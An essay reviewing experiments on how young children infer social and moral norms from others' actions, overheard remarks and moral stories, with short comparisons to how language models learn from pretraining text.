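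A task counted towards a child's score if the child clearly protested. The strongest protests used the language of rules, such as "It does not go like this!" Children could also protest by giving an order such as "Take the thing!", handing Max the object he had left out, or complaining to an adult that he hadn't used it.

Children who had watched the knowing adult protested in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks, and those who had watched the improvising adult in 1.13. Whether the adult had addressed them made no difference. Of the 16 children who watched the stranger handle the objects knowingly, 14 protested at least once. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra had proposed that children treat what they see as general knowledge when an adult signals, by making eye contact or using their name, that a demonstration is meant for them, but these children did so without any such signal.

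The children who saw the knowing adult also copied him more, so they might have protested simply because Max did something different from what they had done. Schmidt and colleagues therefore looked only at tasks in which the child had copied the adult fully. Children still protested in 70 per cent of these tasks after watching the knowing adult and in 42 per cent after watching the improvising one. The child's own action seems to matter too, because protest almost disappeared in the 20 tasks where the child had not copied the adult at all. The gap between 70 and 42 per cent also counts against the simpler explanation that the children just liked the first way better, because they should then have liked it equally whoever showed it.

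Two features of the procedure make the result harder to interpret. The knowing adult raised his index finger three times and hummed with a rising tone at each step, while the improvising one shrugged. The researchers intended these as signs of familiarity, but a raised finger also looks much like the start of a lesson. Every child had also watched Max make silly mistakes in a warm-up, such as trying to push a ball through a hole with his nose, which may have made them quick to correct him. That could be why children protested in about a quarter of tasks even after watching the adult improvise.

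### One odd act with a piece of rubbish

Another possible reason for those protests is that small children assume there is a rule unless they learn otherwise. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, tested this by removing nearly every hint of a rule. In their first experiment, 48 three-year-olds saw an adult rummage in her bag, laugh in surprise at what she found, and do something pointless with it, such as dragging one object towards her with a hooked branch. In the second, with another 48 children, an adult found rubbish on the child's chair, including bits of bark, crumpled paper and a damaged snail shell, and dropped it into a bin bag. An adult later took it out and played with it briefly.

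One group of children was shown the act directly. A second group saw a stranger at the next table do it on purpose, and a third saw the stranger do it by accident, with an "Oops!" Max then reached the same or nearly the same result in a different way. The table gives the average number of tasks, out of four, in which children protested.

| What the child saw | Objects from the adult's bag | Rubbish |
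|---|---|---|
| An adult showing the child the act | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| A stranger doing it on purpose | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| A stranger doing it by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

After seeing a stranger play once with a piece of rubbish, children objected to a different way of doing it about one time in five, compared with about one time in twenty after an accident. Schmidt and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists", meaning that they see norms where there are none. These children seem to have derived what ought to be from what is, which the philosopher David Hume is known for saying cannot be done.

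The accident condition is the most useful control in the experiment. Children in this condition had the same warm-up and saw the same movement with the same objects. If children had merely learned to correct a clumsy puppet, or objected to any change from what they had seen, this group should have protested just as often. They protested less because the movement they saw was not intentional.

The result for the stranger alone is less secure than the paper's title suggests. In their main test, the researchers pooled the children who had been shown the act with those who had seen the stranger do it on purpose, and compared both with the accident group. A t-test on the published averages for just the two groups that watched a stranger gives a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 in each experiment. Since both experiments point the same way, the effect is probably real, but with 16 children in a group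 its size is uncertain. The researchers also left out six children who had not corrected or helped the puppet during the warm-up, which selects for children who are happy to speak up. Their definition of protest included a child who showed Max the original act and said "Like this!", which could be an offer of help.

A stranger handling a snail shell bears little resemblance to a lesson in how to behave. If three-year-olds occasionally infer a rule even from that, they should infer many from the far more regular conduct of a household.

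### From what a group does to what its members should do

In daily life, children mostly see the same kinds of people do the same things repeatedly. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016), in *So it is, so it shall be*, studied what children infer from such regularities. They invented two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, who differed in harmless ways, such as what they ate. They asked children aged four to thirteen, and adults, about individuals who did or did not behave like the rest of their group.

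According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, the children thought that individuals should behave like the rest of their group, and that it was bad for a Hibble to play with the toys Glerks usually played with. Nobody had told the children that Hibbles were supposed to do anything, or that anyone minded if they didn't. The researchers compared children aged four to six, seven to nine and ten to thirteen, and found that the tendency to judge this way declined with age. Adults did not judge as the children did.

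Adults may still infer what is acceptable from what others do, at least to some extent. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, a 2023 article, cites a survey in 30 European countries in which adults rated questionable behaviour such as paying cash to avoid tax. The more common they thought a behaviour was, the more justifiable they found it. The influence could also run the other way, since people who see nothing wrong with dodging tax may assume that everybody does it.

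It is unclear why children take this step. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that it comes from an early wish to identify with one's cultural group. Tworek and Cimpian trace it partly to a tendency to explain customs by the qualities of the things involved. When asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, most of us think of a quality of roses, such as their beauty, rather than history or advertising. If people give roses because roses are beautiful, giving them seems a good thing to do. Their five studies, with 629 children and adults, supported this account.

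Their account doesn't require a special faculty for norms. *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development* reports a finding that doesn't require one either. Children aged four to nine say it is wrong for an animal to behave unlike others of its kind, even though the animal has broken no agreement with them. When a small child says "wrong", she may sometimes mean only that animals or things of that kind don't normally behave that way. A child who protests to Max could mean only this too, although one who tells him "You must use this!" is at least trying to change what he does.

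### Working out how far a rule reaches

A child who knows there is a rule still has to work out what it covers. The girl at the dinner table saw her brother scolded for slipping meat to the dog. The rule could be about meat, about feeding the dog at the table, or about letting the dog get any food. If she guesses too broadly, more examples of the rule won't contradict her, because every example of a narrow rule also fits a broader one. She may not need correction, however, since children face the same problem with words and learn what "dog" means without anyone listing all the things that are not dogs.

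Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, take their answer from research on word learning. It is called the size principle. Suppose that one possible rule covers k kinds of act, and that examples come at random from the acts it covers. The probability of any particular example is then 1/k, and the probability of n examples is

p(examples | rule) = (1/k)ⁿ

as long as they all fall under the rule. If even one falls outside it, the probability is zero. A rule that covers a lot spreads its probability thinly, so it loses ground each time an example also fits a narrower rule.

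In the girl's case, suppose the narrow rule is "don't give the dog food at the table", which covers four kinds of act: handing him meat, dropping him a crust, tossing him a bone and holding out a plate for him to lick. The broad rule, "don't let the dog get food at the table", covers those four and four more: leaving a plate within his reach, failing to pick up a fallen crust, not stopping a cousin who feeds him, and leaving the kitchen door open. Over a month she sees relatives scolded three times, each time after someone had given the dog food.

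Under the narrow rule each scolding has a probability of 1/4, so the three together have a probability of 1/64. Under the broad rule these probabilities are 1/8 and 1/512. The three scoldings are therefore eight times as likely under the narrow rule. If the girl began by thinking the two rules equally likely, she should now give the narrow one a probability of 8/9. She can favour it without anyone correcting her or telling her that leaving the door open is fine, because it would be an odd coincidence under the broad rule for all three scoldings to involve giving.

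The result also depends on how likely she thought each rule was beforehand. If she had first thought the broad rule four times as likely as the narrow one, the same three scoldings would leave her favouring the narrow rule by only 2 to 1.

Nichols and colleagues studied how people learn the difference between causing an outcome and allowing it. Many moral rules forbid doing something without requiring people to prevent it. The rule against stealing, for example, doesn't oblige me to stop every thief. Some psychologists attribute such distinctions to emotion, and others to an innate moral grammar like the inborn grammar that Noam Chomsky proposed for language. Nichols and colleagues argue that a learner could infer them statistically from a few examples. The blog Judgment Misguided describes their experiments in *Learning social rules* (2016). People who saw examples in which somebody caused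 an outcome applied the rule to other cases of causing it, but not to people who had merely failed to prevent it.

#### Where the examples come from

The arithmetic assumes what researchers call strong sampling, in which the examples are drawn at random, with equal chances, from the acts that the rule covers. Suppose instead that the girl's father comments on whatever happens at the table, and she learns only whether that act is forbidden. Under both rules, he would scold someone who hands the dog meat, so three such scoldings don't change the odds.

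The inference is also weaker if the relatives give the dog food more often than they let him get it in some other way. If they give it nine times as often, the probability under the broad rule that all three scoldings will be about giving is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The odds in favour of the narrow rule then fall from 8 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1. In that case, the girl would learn more from what her father doesn't scold. If he steps over a plate on the floor without a word, that is stronger evidence against the broad rule than another scolding for handing over meat would be.

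Small children take some account of where examples come from. In a 2010 experiment by Tamar Kushnir and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds saw somebody take blue flowers from a box that held mostly red circles. They could infer from the contents of the box, as well as the choice, that the person liked blue flowers.

#### An island with two groups

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people use the size principle to decide whom a rule applies to. They showed participants an island of about a hundred Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. Participants watched a video that picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and heard "This is against the rule" each time. They then had to say whether other islanders with ribbons were also breaking the rule.

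The groups behaved alike, so participants could not rely on a difference in habits. The experiment varied the share of islanders who belonged to the group that supplied the examples. If Glerks make up a fifth of the island and all four offenders are Glerks, that is a striking coincidence unless the rule applies only to Glerks, but if they make up four fifths, it is unsurprising even if the rule applies to everyone.

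The responses of the 480 adults largely fit the principle. Adults applied the rule to the other group 28 per cent of the time when the offenders' group made up a fifth of the population, and 48 per cent of the time when it made up four fifths. Among 120 children aged five to eight, the seven- and eight-year-olds showed a similar pattern. They applied the rule to everyone, including a visitor to the island, in 24 per cent of the usable trials when the offenders came from the small group and in 55 per cent when they came from the large one. For five- and six-year-olds, the figures were 62 per cent with the small group and 58 per cent with the large one, so group size made no clear difference to these answers. When Partington and colleagues asked children to put the rule in their own words, the wording did vary with group size, more so among older children.

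People of all ages also applied the rule more widely than the formula predicts. With four examples from a fifth of the island, someone who started with no preference should favour the narrow rule by 5⁴, or 625, to 1. But about half the children's answers and over a quarter of the adults' extended the rule to the other group. People seem to start by strongly expecting a rule to apply to everybody, and to give up that expectation slowly.

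The learners in this experiment were not corrected, but they didn't learn from conduct alone, because a voice labelled each offence. The experiment resembles the brother's scolding more than the stranger with the snail shell. An earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, covering 1,369 children aged four to thirteen, also found that the children's inferences about new norms were suitably sensitive to the evidence. However, in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and colleagues (2017) describe the size principle as an extra assumption added to an older theory of generalisation, and regard its standing as a general law as far from settled.

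The principle also doesn't explain why children think anything ought to be done. Suppose there are four ways to get a block into a gutter and an adult uses the suction head. His choice is four times as likely if only the suction head will do as it is if any way will do. But it is equally likely if he must use the suction head and if he simply likes using it, and his liking it involves no rule. Something else has to lead the child to infer a rule, whether it is the adult seeming to know what the thing is for or the child's own readiness to see rules everywhere.

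### The same arithmetic in next-token training

Pretraining lowers a model's loss by raising the probability of the text that came next, so it also rewards a narrow fit to positive examples. Suppose a sentence could continue in eight ways but only four turn up. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all eight adds log 8, or 2.08, to its loss each time, while one that spreads it evenly over the four adds log 4, or 1.39. After three examples the gap is 2.08, or log 8, which corresponds to the same odds of 8 to 1 that the girl arrived at. The model can learn what doesn't occur without any document being marked as an error.

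The likeness is limited. The Bayesian learner weighs a list of rules against each other, whereas training adjusts a language model's parameters a little at a time, with no guarantee of reaching the result that Bayes' rule would give. More importantly, the four continuations are things people write, not acts that a rule forbids. People write about what is unusual or exciting, so a crime novel contains far more murders than uneventful evenings, and a model that predicts it well has learned what happens in crime novels. To learn the rule against murder from such a book, the model has to use how the characters react and why the author expects readers to care.

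Sampling is therefore at least as much of a problem for the model as for the girl. A model trained on many accounts of scoldings learns which scoldings people write down. Its training text rarely includes events like a father stepping over a plate in silence, because hardly anyone records them.

### Games and morals

None of the acts in the puppet experiments hurt anyone, and the children's protests may show only that they understand games. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) interpret much of this research that way, arguing that children of two and three already understand the rules that define a game and apply them to any player who joins in. The rule to use the suction head resembles the rule that bishops move diagonally, which a child can know without having learned not to hit. Paulus and Schmidt, in *The early development of the normative mind*, also separate research on children's reasoning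 about other people's welfare, which they call morality, from research on norms in imitation.

Children seem to make a similar distinction. Partington and colleagues cite earlier work by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello suggesting that children apply moral norms to everyone but conventional norms only to their own group. The puppet experiments show that children can infer conventions from conduct alone, but because children treat the two kinds of norm differently, extending this result to morality would require a further argument. I think part of it does extend, because both kinds require a child to move from what one person did to what anyone should do, which these children could do. But a child might also come to think hitting is wrong because she sees that it hurts, and then she would not need to learn the rule from anyone's conduct.

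It is also uncertain why children care about conventions. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) point out that earlier studies had not fully ruled out other motives for performing conventional actions. Protest is better evidence than imitation that children care about the convention itself, since a child gains little by correcting a puppet, but she may still hope to please the adult whose way of doing things she defends.

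### Norms that nobody holds

There was no norm to learn in the rubbish experiment, so every child who protested had made one up. This both supports and complicates the argument that children acquire norms largely from observation. It suggests that children need very little to form a rule, but also that many of the rules they form must be wrong. A child who turned every deliberate act into a duty would soon be unable to do anything, and Schmidt and colleagues accept that children cannot be doing this with every act they see.

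So children must somehow discard the false norms. More observation could help. If the next three adults push the block along with a finger, a child may start to think the suction head is optional. Feedback could help too, for instance when a parent laughs at a child who insists on using the suction head. The decline that Roberts and colleagues found between the ages of four and thirteen is what we would expect if children discard false norms, but it doesn't show whether observation or feedback was responsible.

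In *Rational rules*, Nichols gives a statistical account of how children might come to see fewer actions as duties. He argues that learners can infer a general principle of liberty, under which anything the rules don't forbid is allowed. Three-year-olds who tell off the puppet Max for handling a piece of bark the wrong way either haven't inferred that principle or don't apply it to puppets.

### Who chooses the possible rules

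Nativists, who hold that much of moral knowledge is inborn, can accept every calculation above and still ask where the two rules came from. The girl compared "don't give" with "don't let". She did not consider "don't feed the dog on a Tuesday", "don't feed the dog if you are a boy" or "don't do the three things that people have been scolded for", though these may fit what she saw just as well. The last is the narrowest, so it scores highest under the size principle. Partington and colleagues point out that if a learner gave every logically possible rule the same initial probability, the best one would always be the rule that covers only the examples already seen, and the learner would never generalise. Their model avoids this by allowing only two rules.

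Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, address the challenge for one case. After seeing a single violation, in which somebody deliberately caused an outcome, participants concluded that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not allowing it. The size principle alone can't justify such confidence from one observation, which in the dog example would yield odds of only 2 to 1. The participants must have already expected rules to be of this type, and a nativist will say they were born with that expectation.

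Ayars and Nichols argue that people could have learned to expect a new rule to be about what one does, because most of the rules they know are. They call this expectation an overhypothesis, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term. Someone who has opened ten bags of marbles and found only one colour in each can guess the colour of an eleventh bag from one marble. In the same way, a child who has learned twenty rules about what not to do will assume the twenty-first is one too.

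This reply seems to me to explain the strength of the expectation well, but not so well where its terms come from. A child can notice that her first twenty rules were all about doing only if she can already tell doing from letting happen and treats the difference as worth tracking. Likewise, the marbles only help someone who sorts them by colour rather than by the order in which they went into the bag. The learner must therefore have some way of sorting acts before she sees the first example.

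It is similarly unclear where children get the expectation that rules apply to everyone. Partington and colleagues leave the question open and mention a learned overhypothesis as one possibility. The expectation was strongest in the youngest children, the five- and six-year-olds, who have met the fewest rules. This is some evidence for an inborn starting point, since an expectation built up from experience might be weakest at that age. But children that young may also have spent most of their lives among household and nursery rules that really do apply to everyone in the room.

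## Studies of what children learn from talk and reactions not addressed to them

In the island experiment, a voice told participants which acts broke the rule. At home, children pick up much of this from adults who are speaking to someone else, as when a mother snaps at an older brother or a father complains about the neighbours on the phone. The girl at the dinner table learned the rule about the dog this way. Psychologists have tested whether much younger children make use of anger aimed at another person, and have compared remarks that children overhear with remarks that adults make to them directly.

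### An angry stranger

In *Emotional Eavesdropping*, Repacholi and Meltzoff (2007) tested 96 toddlers aged 18 months. Each sat on a parent's lap across a table from an experimenter, who twice showed the child what a toy could do. She pulled a plastic dumbbell apart with a pop, squashed a collapsible cup, or pressed a buzzer with a stick. A stranger then came in, sat down with a magazine and watched the experimenter repeat the action. With an angry face and voice, the stranger told her, "That's aggravating! That's so annoying!" The experimenter replied calmly that she had found it interesting, and the stranger snapped back. The exchange lasted about seven seconds. The researchers had chosen words that toddlers rarely know, so the children had to rely on the stranger's face and tone.

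The woman then put on a neutral expression and either stayed where she could see the child or left the room. The experimenter put the toy in front of the child, said "Here", and looked down at a stopwatch for twenty seconds. For a third group of toddlers, the woman made her remarks in a neutral voice and stayed. Every child went through the procedure with all three toys. In a second experiment, with 72 other toddlers, the woman always stayed, but in one group she turned her chair after her outburst so that her back was to the child. The table shows the average number of acts, out of three, that the toddlers copied.

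| The woman's behaviour | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Angry, then able to see the child | 1.69 | 1.67 |
| Neutral, then able to see the child | 2.28 | 2.33 |
| Angry, then out of the room | 2.78 | – |
| Angry, then with her back turned | – | 2.71 |

In the first experiment, toddlers took about five seconds to touch the toy when the woman who had been angry could see them, while the other groups took less than one. They also kept glancing at her. They probably hadn't just caught her mood, because they looked no more upset during her outburst than toddlers who had heard the neutral exchange. A bad mood should also have lasted after she left, but toddlers touched the toy quickly when she was gone.

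### A rule or a risk

The toddlers tested after the woman had left copied almost everything. Any remaining restraint reduced their copying by at most 0.22 acts on average, out of a maximum of three. A rule against pulling the dumbbell apart would still have applied in her absence. The toddlers instead behaved as if they had learned that this particular woman gets angry when she sees people do it, a risk they could avoid by waiting until she had gone.

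Repacholi and Meltzoff think the toddlers saw the act as "forbidden". But they also suggest that the toddlers expected the woman to get angry only if she could see them, which would explain both experiments even if the toddlers had no idea of a rule. In later versions, toddlers also copied freely when the woman was reading a magazine. Repacholi and Meltzoff (2018) are closer to the second explanation, presenting eavesdropping as a way for infants to predict how a person will behave. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes a related finding with 14-month-olds. When an adult shows a feeling about an object without addressing the infants, they treat the feeling as information about that adult and expect her to act accordingly later.

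Still, Repacholi and Meltzoff measured the toddlers' restraint, which is performance and can't settle what the toddlers had acquired. A better test, which Repacholi and Meltzoff did not try, would be whether a toddler objects when someone else pulls the dumbbell apart after the woman has gone, much as three-year-olds objected to the puppet Max.

The toddlers also had little reason to infer a rule. One adult objected and the other didn't, and the one who didn't was friendlier and then handed them the toy. A child who concluded that only the angry woman objected would have been right. At home, a mother who objects to something will probably object again, and other adults may back her up. The boys in Walters and Parke's study did resist the forbidden toys when left alone after seeing a child punished, but an adult had told them the rule beforehand. The laboratory experiment with toddlers shows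 that they can use anger aimed at someone else, but it is weak evidence about what years of such scenes would teach them.

### Insults over the phone

Children can also overhear opinions about people they have never met. *The Influence of Direct and Overheard Messages on Children’s Attitudes* (Lane, Conder and Rottman, 2019) compared overheard with direct remarks, using the same nine seconds of speech for both. In the larger of its two studies, 99 children aged four to nine each played a picture-finding game with a researcher. With a third of the children, she looked up from the game and said that the members of an invented group, such as the Gearoos, were "really bad people" who ate disgusting food, wore weird clothes and had an ugly language. With another third, she answered her phone, turned aside in her chair and said the same thing into it. The remaining children heard nothing about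 the group. A second researcher then asked each child about the group.

Of the children who had heard nothing, 67 per cent wanted to be friends with a member of the group, compared with 39 per cent of those who had overheard the insults and 21 per cent of those who had heard them directly. Overheard insults also lowered children's ratings of how good the group was by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and direct insults lowered them by 0.39. On both measures, overhearing the insults had about 60 per cent of the effect of hearing them directly. The difference between overheard and direct insults was statistically reliable only for the goodness ratings. With 33 children in each condition, the gap between 39 and 21 per cent could be due to chance.

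In the smaller study, overhearing seemed to have little influence. The researcher had walked about a metre away to take the call, and Lane and colleagues suspect that the children heard her less well or thought she wanted privacy. The study was also weak, because the order of the questions confused some children and only 29 of the 54 remained in the main analysis. The conditions in the larger study favoured overhearing, because nearly all the children looked at the researcher while she was on the phone, and she mentioned in the call that somebody was coming to talk to them about this group. Much of the talk around children at home gives them no such hint that it will matter to them.

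In Conder's thesis, *Overhearing Children's and Adults' Negative Messages Influences Children's Intergroup Attitudes*, 131 children aged three to nine overheard someone either insult an invented group or make no claim about it. Those who heard the insults thought worse of the group, both immediately and two weeks later. In Conder and Lane's *Overhearing Brief Negative Messages has Lasting Effects on Children's Attitudes* (2020), children overheard the message on a video call. The Society for Research in Child Development (2021) reports in a summary that whether the caller was a child or an adult made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to.

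These are effects on liking, which is different from accepting a norm. Lane and colleagues also asked the children whether it would be all right to tease a Gearoo, or to take their crackers, at a school with no rule against it. The insults had no effect on the answers, whether children had overheard them or heard them directly. But the caller had said nothing about how to treat Gearoos. A fairer test of whether overhearing teaches norms would have children overhear someone say that teasing Gearoos is fine.

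Overheard opinions about conduct seem to influence some children. In an experiment with 120 children, two adults praised or criticised another child's generosity and presented their view as one that many people held. Children of nearly six shared more after overhearing praise than after overhearing criticism, but children of about four did not.

### A classmate called smart

An overheard remark can also lead a child to break a rule she knows. *Young children are more likely to cheat* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 200 children aged three and five played a guessing game and were told not to peek. Some overheard an experimenter tell another adult that an absent classmate was smart, and the others overheard a conversation that was not about people. The five-year-olds cheated significantly more if they had overheard the praise, but the three-year-olds did not.

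The five-year-olds may have gathered from the remark that this adult thinks highly of smart children, and peeking was a way to look smart. If so, the remark gave them a motive to go against a norm they had just heard, even though nobody had said anything in favour of cheating. The adult was only being kind about a classmate and is unlikely to have wanted this result. Someone who counted only what adults tell children about honesty would have missed the remark.

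Zhao and colleagues did not test another group of children who heard the praise directly, but some of the same researchers had done so in earlier work. UC San Diego's *Kids Praised for Being Smart Are More Likely to Cheat* reports that children as young as three behaved differently after "You are so smart" than after "You did very well this time." Direct praise therefore seems to affect an age group that overheard praise did not. The University of Wollongong's *Telling a young child they are ‘smart’ seems like a good idea* describes a newer experiment in which 64.3 per cent of children cheated after an adult told them they were smart, compared with 35.7 per cent of those who received no explanation for their success. Comparisons across separate studies are loose, but these are consistent with the result for the Gearoos in suggesting that a remark affects a child more when an adult addresses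 it to her.

### Quarrels and stories at home

Laboratory studies can vary who hears what, but they can't show how often such scenes occur at home or what children do about them there. The psychologist Judy Dunn spent years visiting families to find out, starting with observations of mothers and siblings after a second child arrived. Kramer (2010), in *Ingredients of Successful Sibling Relationships*, credits this work with providing the clearest picture of how siblings behave towards each other at home, including how quickly they switch between friendliness and hostility.

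In the 1980s, Dunn and Penny Munn observed second-born toddlers in and around Cambridge, England, and noted what each toddler did while the mother and the older child argued. The toddlers seldom ignored these disputes. Some watched closely, others laughed or joined in, and their response depended partly on how the older child was feeling. In *The beginnings of social understanding*, Dunn (1988) argued that toddlers come to understand family rules partly because their own interests are at stake in family quarrels.

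Dunn and Munn also studied quarrels between the toddlers and their siblings, at 18 and 24 months. According to a summary by Kramer, Perozynski and Chung (1999), children whose mothers stepped in argued in more elaborate ways. They gave reasons for their prohibitions, referred to social rules and tried to make peace. This association could arise in several ways. Mothers who step in may teach their children to argue, children who already argue well may draw their mothers in, or both may be more common in talkative families. The toddler was also a party to these quarrels, so whatever the mother said was partly direct feedback to the toddler.

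Kramer and colleagues also describe work by Ross and colleagues (1994) with four-year-olds who had two-year-old siblings. When parents stayed out of a conflict, the children broke rules of fairness and the older child dominated. If the four-year-olds knew those rules, they resembled the toddlers with the angry woman, because their conduct depended on whether an adult took part.

Studies of this kind record what children say and do. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a plan to visit fifty second-born children at home at 33, 39 and 45 months and to note their justifications, their excuses and their talk about other people. Such notes can show that a child used a rule on a particular day, but not where she learned it. A toddler who says "not on the table" may have heard her mother say it to her brother, or may have been told it herself when no observer was there. Recording every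 hour would help establish when she heard the rule, but if she had heard it both ways, the recording would not show which had taught her. First-born children also learn the household rules, without an older sibling to watch, but comparing them with second-borns would be hard to interpret because parents also treat the two differently in other ways.

In the 1990s, Peggy Miller and colleagues recorded six families in Taipei and six in Chicago telling stories about things their two-and-a-half-year-olds had done, either with the child or in front of them. The Taipei families told many more stories about misdeeds and emphasized the rule the child had broken. The Chicago families more often left misdeeds out or made them funny. When a mother tells a visitor how her daughter scribbled on the wall, the daughter overhears a judgement on her own conduct, perhaps days after the event. This counts as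 direct feedback, although the mother is talking to somebody else.

The recordings are good evidence of what these children heard, but they can't show how the stories affected them, because there were only twelve families and families in Taipei and Chicago differ in many ways besides their stories. Taipei parents who tell such stories presumably also correct their children in other ways. A test of whether the stories matter would need to persuade some families to tell more of them, then compare their children with children in other families.

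### Overhearing and reading

Overheard talk is the part of childhood experience most like a language model's training text. Children who watched an adult attack the Bobo doll saw the event itself, whereas a child who overhears a phone call gets only words about absent people and events, meant for another listener. Most pretraining documents are like this. Someone who complains about a flatmate on a forum is writing for its other users, and a judge writes mainly for the parties and other lawyers. The model is trained on the complaint, the replies and the ruling, though it is neither the person accused nor the one addressed. Nobody simplifies the text for the model or checks that it has understood.

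The experiments with insults and praise suggest that overhearing a remark teaches a child less effectively than being addressed directly. This weakness may not apply to pretraining, because the reason for it could be specific to children. A child who is spoken to directly has reason to think that the remark concerns her and that the speaker expects something of her. The pretraining loss does not give less weight to text that was meant for somebody else.

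A child also knows many of the people she overhears. By the age of five she has years of evidence about whether her uncle exaggerates and whether her mother means what she says. A model has only indirect signs of who is writing, such as a username, a publisher or a way of spelling. These can help it predict what the writer will say next, but the loss rewards accurate prediction of a bigot's next sentence as much as a judge's. A model can therefore learn to tell the two apart without giving one more authority than the other.

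Text also lacks faces and voices. The toddlers could understand little of what the angry woman said and relied almost entirely on her expression and tone. A transcript would omit both unless the writer described them, so a language model would have to infer her anger from her words.

The largest difference is that the child has something to gain or lose. The toddlers held back when the woman could see them because she might get angry at them next. The five-year-olds probably cheated more because they wanted an adult to think they were smart. During pretraining, nothing a model does can anger a document's writer or win the writer's approval. This could make text a better source for learning what a norm requires, since the model has no scolding to avoid and may learn simply that people object to the act. But children also follow norms partly because they fear scolding and hope for praise, and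 pretraining gives a model neither of these reasons.

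## Experiments with moral stories

Children hear about absent people in stories as well as in overheard talk. Unlike an overheard phone call, a story is usually picked for the child by an adult, often for its lesson. Parents and teachers have told stories about honesty for generations, but psychologists had done little to test their effect before *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014). The study compared four well-known tales to find out whether a child who has just heard a story about honesty is more likely to tell the truth.

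### A story between the peek and the question

Lee and colleagues tested 268 children aged three to seven in two Canadian cities. Each child sat with their back to a table and guessed what toys were on it from the sounds they made, such as a duck's quack. The experimenter then put out a toy that played a tune from a greeting card, which gave no clue to what the toy was. She said she had left a storybook in her car, told the child not to turn round, and left the room for a minute while hidden cameras filmed the child. Of the 268 children, 198 turned round and looked.

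When the experimenter came back, she covered the toy and read the child one of four stories. In "Pinocchio", the puppet's nose grows when he lies. In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a real wolf appears, and the wolf eats him along with his sheep. In "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", George admits to his father that he cut down the tree, and his father praises his honesty. The control story, "The Tortoise and the Hare", has nothing to do with lying.

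The experimenter then asked whether it was OK to tell lies, and asked the child to be like George, or not to be like Pinocchio or the shepherd boy. She asked children in the control group only to tell the truth. Finally, she asked whether the child had peeked. Any peeking had happened before the story, so the stories could affect only whether children admitted it.

The researchers had expected all three moral stories to work, but only the one about Washington did. In this experiment, about 30 per cent of the peekers confessed after the control story and 50 per cent after the Washington story, according to *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The effect did not vary reliably with age.

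Lee and colleagues write that children who heard the Washington story were more than three times less likely to lie, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. The figure comes from an odds ratio of 3.13, which compares odds rather than probabilities. When confessions rise from 30 to 50 per cent, the odds of confessing rise from 3:7 to 1:1, or by a factor of 2.3, but the share of children who lie falls only from 70 to 50 per cent. The percentages are rounded, and 2.3 is well inside the published confidence interval of 1.42 to 6.92. Later in the paper, they call the effect modest and put the fall in lying at about 18 per cent.

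### Changing the ending

To find out why the Washington story had worked, Lee and colleagues read another 60 children a version in which George denies cutting down the tree. His father finds out, takes away his axe and says he is very disappointed that George lied. Children who heard this version did not confess significantly more often than the control group. Lee and colleagues conclude that praising honesty may do more for young children than warning them about lying.

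This is plausible given the choice facing a child who has just peeked. She could get into trouble for peeking if she confesses, and for lying if she denies it and somebody finds out. "Pinocchio" makes lying look more dangerous, but it doesn't make confessing safer, and she may think nobody saw her. From the Washington story, she could conclude that an adult might be pleased with her for confessing. Children who had watched a classmate win a reward for admitting to peeking could have drawn the same conclusion.

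However, the new version changed the consequence and also removed George's confession, so children no longer heard about a boy owning up or being praised for it. To separate the effects of the confession and the praise, experimenters would need a version in which George confesses and his father says nothing. Adding a reward made little difference in several of the experiments with filmed models, so the confession may matter more than the praise.

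The instructions also differed between stories, since only children who heard about Washington had a hero to imitate. Lee and colleagues describe the procedure for the new version as otherwise identical to the original, which, taken literally, means that the experimenter asked children to be like a boy who had just lied to his father. Lee and colleagues also compared each version only with the control story. One version can differ significantly from the control and the other not, even when the difference between the two versions is small enough to be chance.

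### Repetitions in other countries

Sai and colleagues made the missing comparison, giving the same task to 108 five- and six-year-olds at a kindergarten in eastern China but using stories about Chinese figures. In one, Guo Moruo confesses to picking his uncle's flowers, and his uncle praises him. In another, Sima Guang falsely tells his father that he has found a way to make walnuts easier to peel, and his father punishes him. In the neutral story, Zu Ti gets up early to practise with his sword.

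All 108 children peeked. Of the 36 in each group, 13 confessed after the story about Guo Moruo, in which honesty is praised, 5 after the one about Sima Guang, in which lying is punished, and 3 after the neutral one about Zu Ti. Significantly more children confessed after the story of praised honesty than after the story of punished lying (p = 0.035) or the neutral story. Because so few children confessed, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio against the neutral story runs from 1.6 to 24.

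*The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour* (Liang, Wang and Zhou, 2025) reports much the same result for 160 older children, aged seven to eleven, at primary schools in Ningbo. The experiment used the tales of Washington, the shepherd boy and the tortoise. The researchers classed 79 per cent of the children who heard about Washington as honest, compared with 43 per cent of the control group. But they counted children who had never peeked as honest, and the children heard the story after the temptation, so it can't have stopped anybody from peeking. If fewer children in the Washington group happened to peek, that alone would raise the group's score.

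Liang and colleagues report no effect at the age of eleven, but this is weak evidence. They had only nine eleven-year-olds in the Washington group and eight in the control group, and seven of those eight were already honest. They also give 46.9 per cent as the overall figure for the shepherd-boy story, but that is the figure for the seven- and eight-year-olds. Across all age groups, 30 of 53 children were honest, or 57 per cent. When Liang and colleagues changed the ending of the Washington story for another 50 children, 60 per cent were honest. That is 17 points above the control group, about the same gain as Lee and colleagues reported for the original story, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Stories about punished lying may therefore have a smaller effect rather than no effect.

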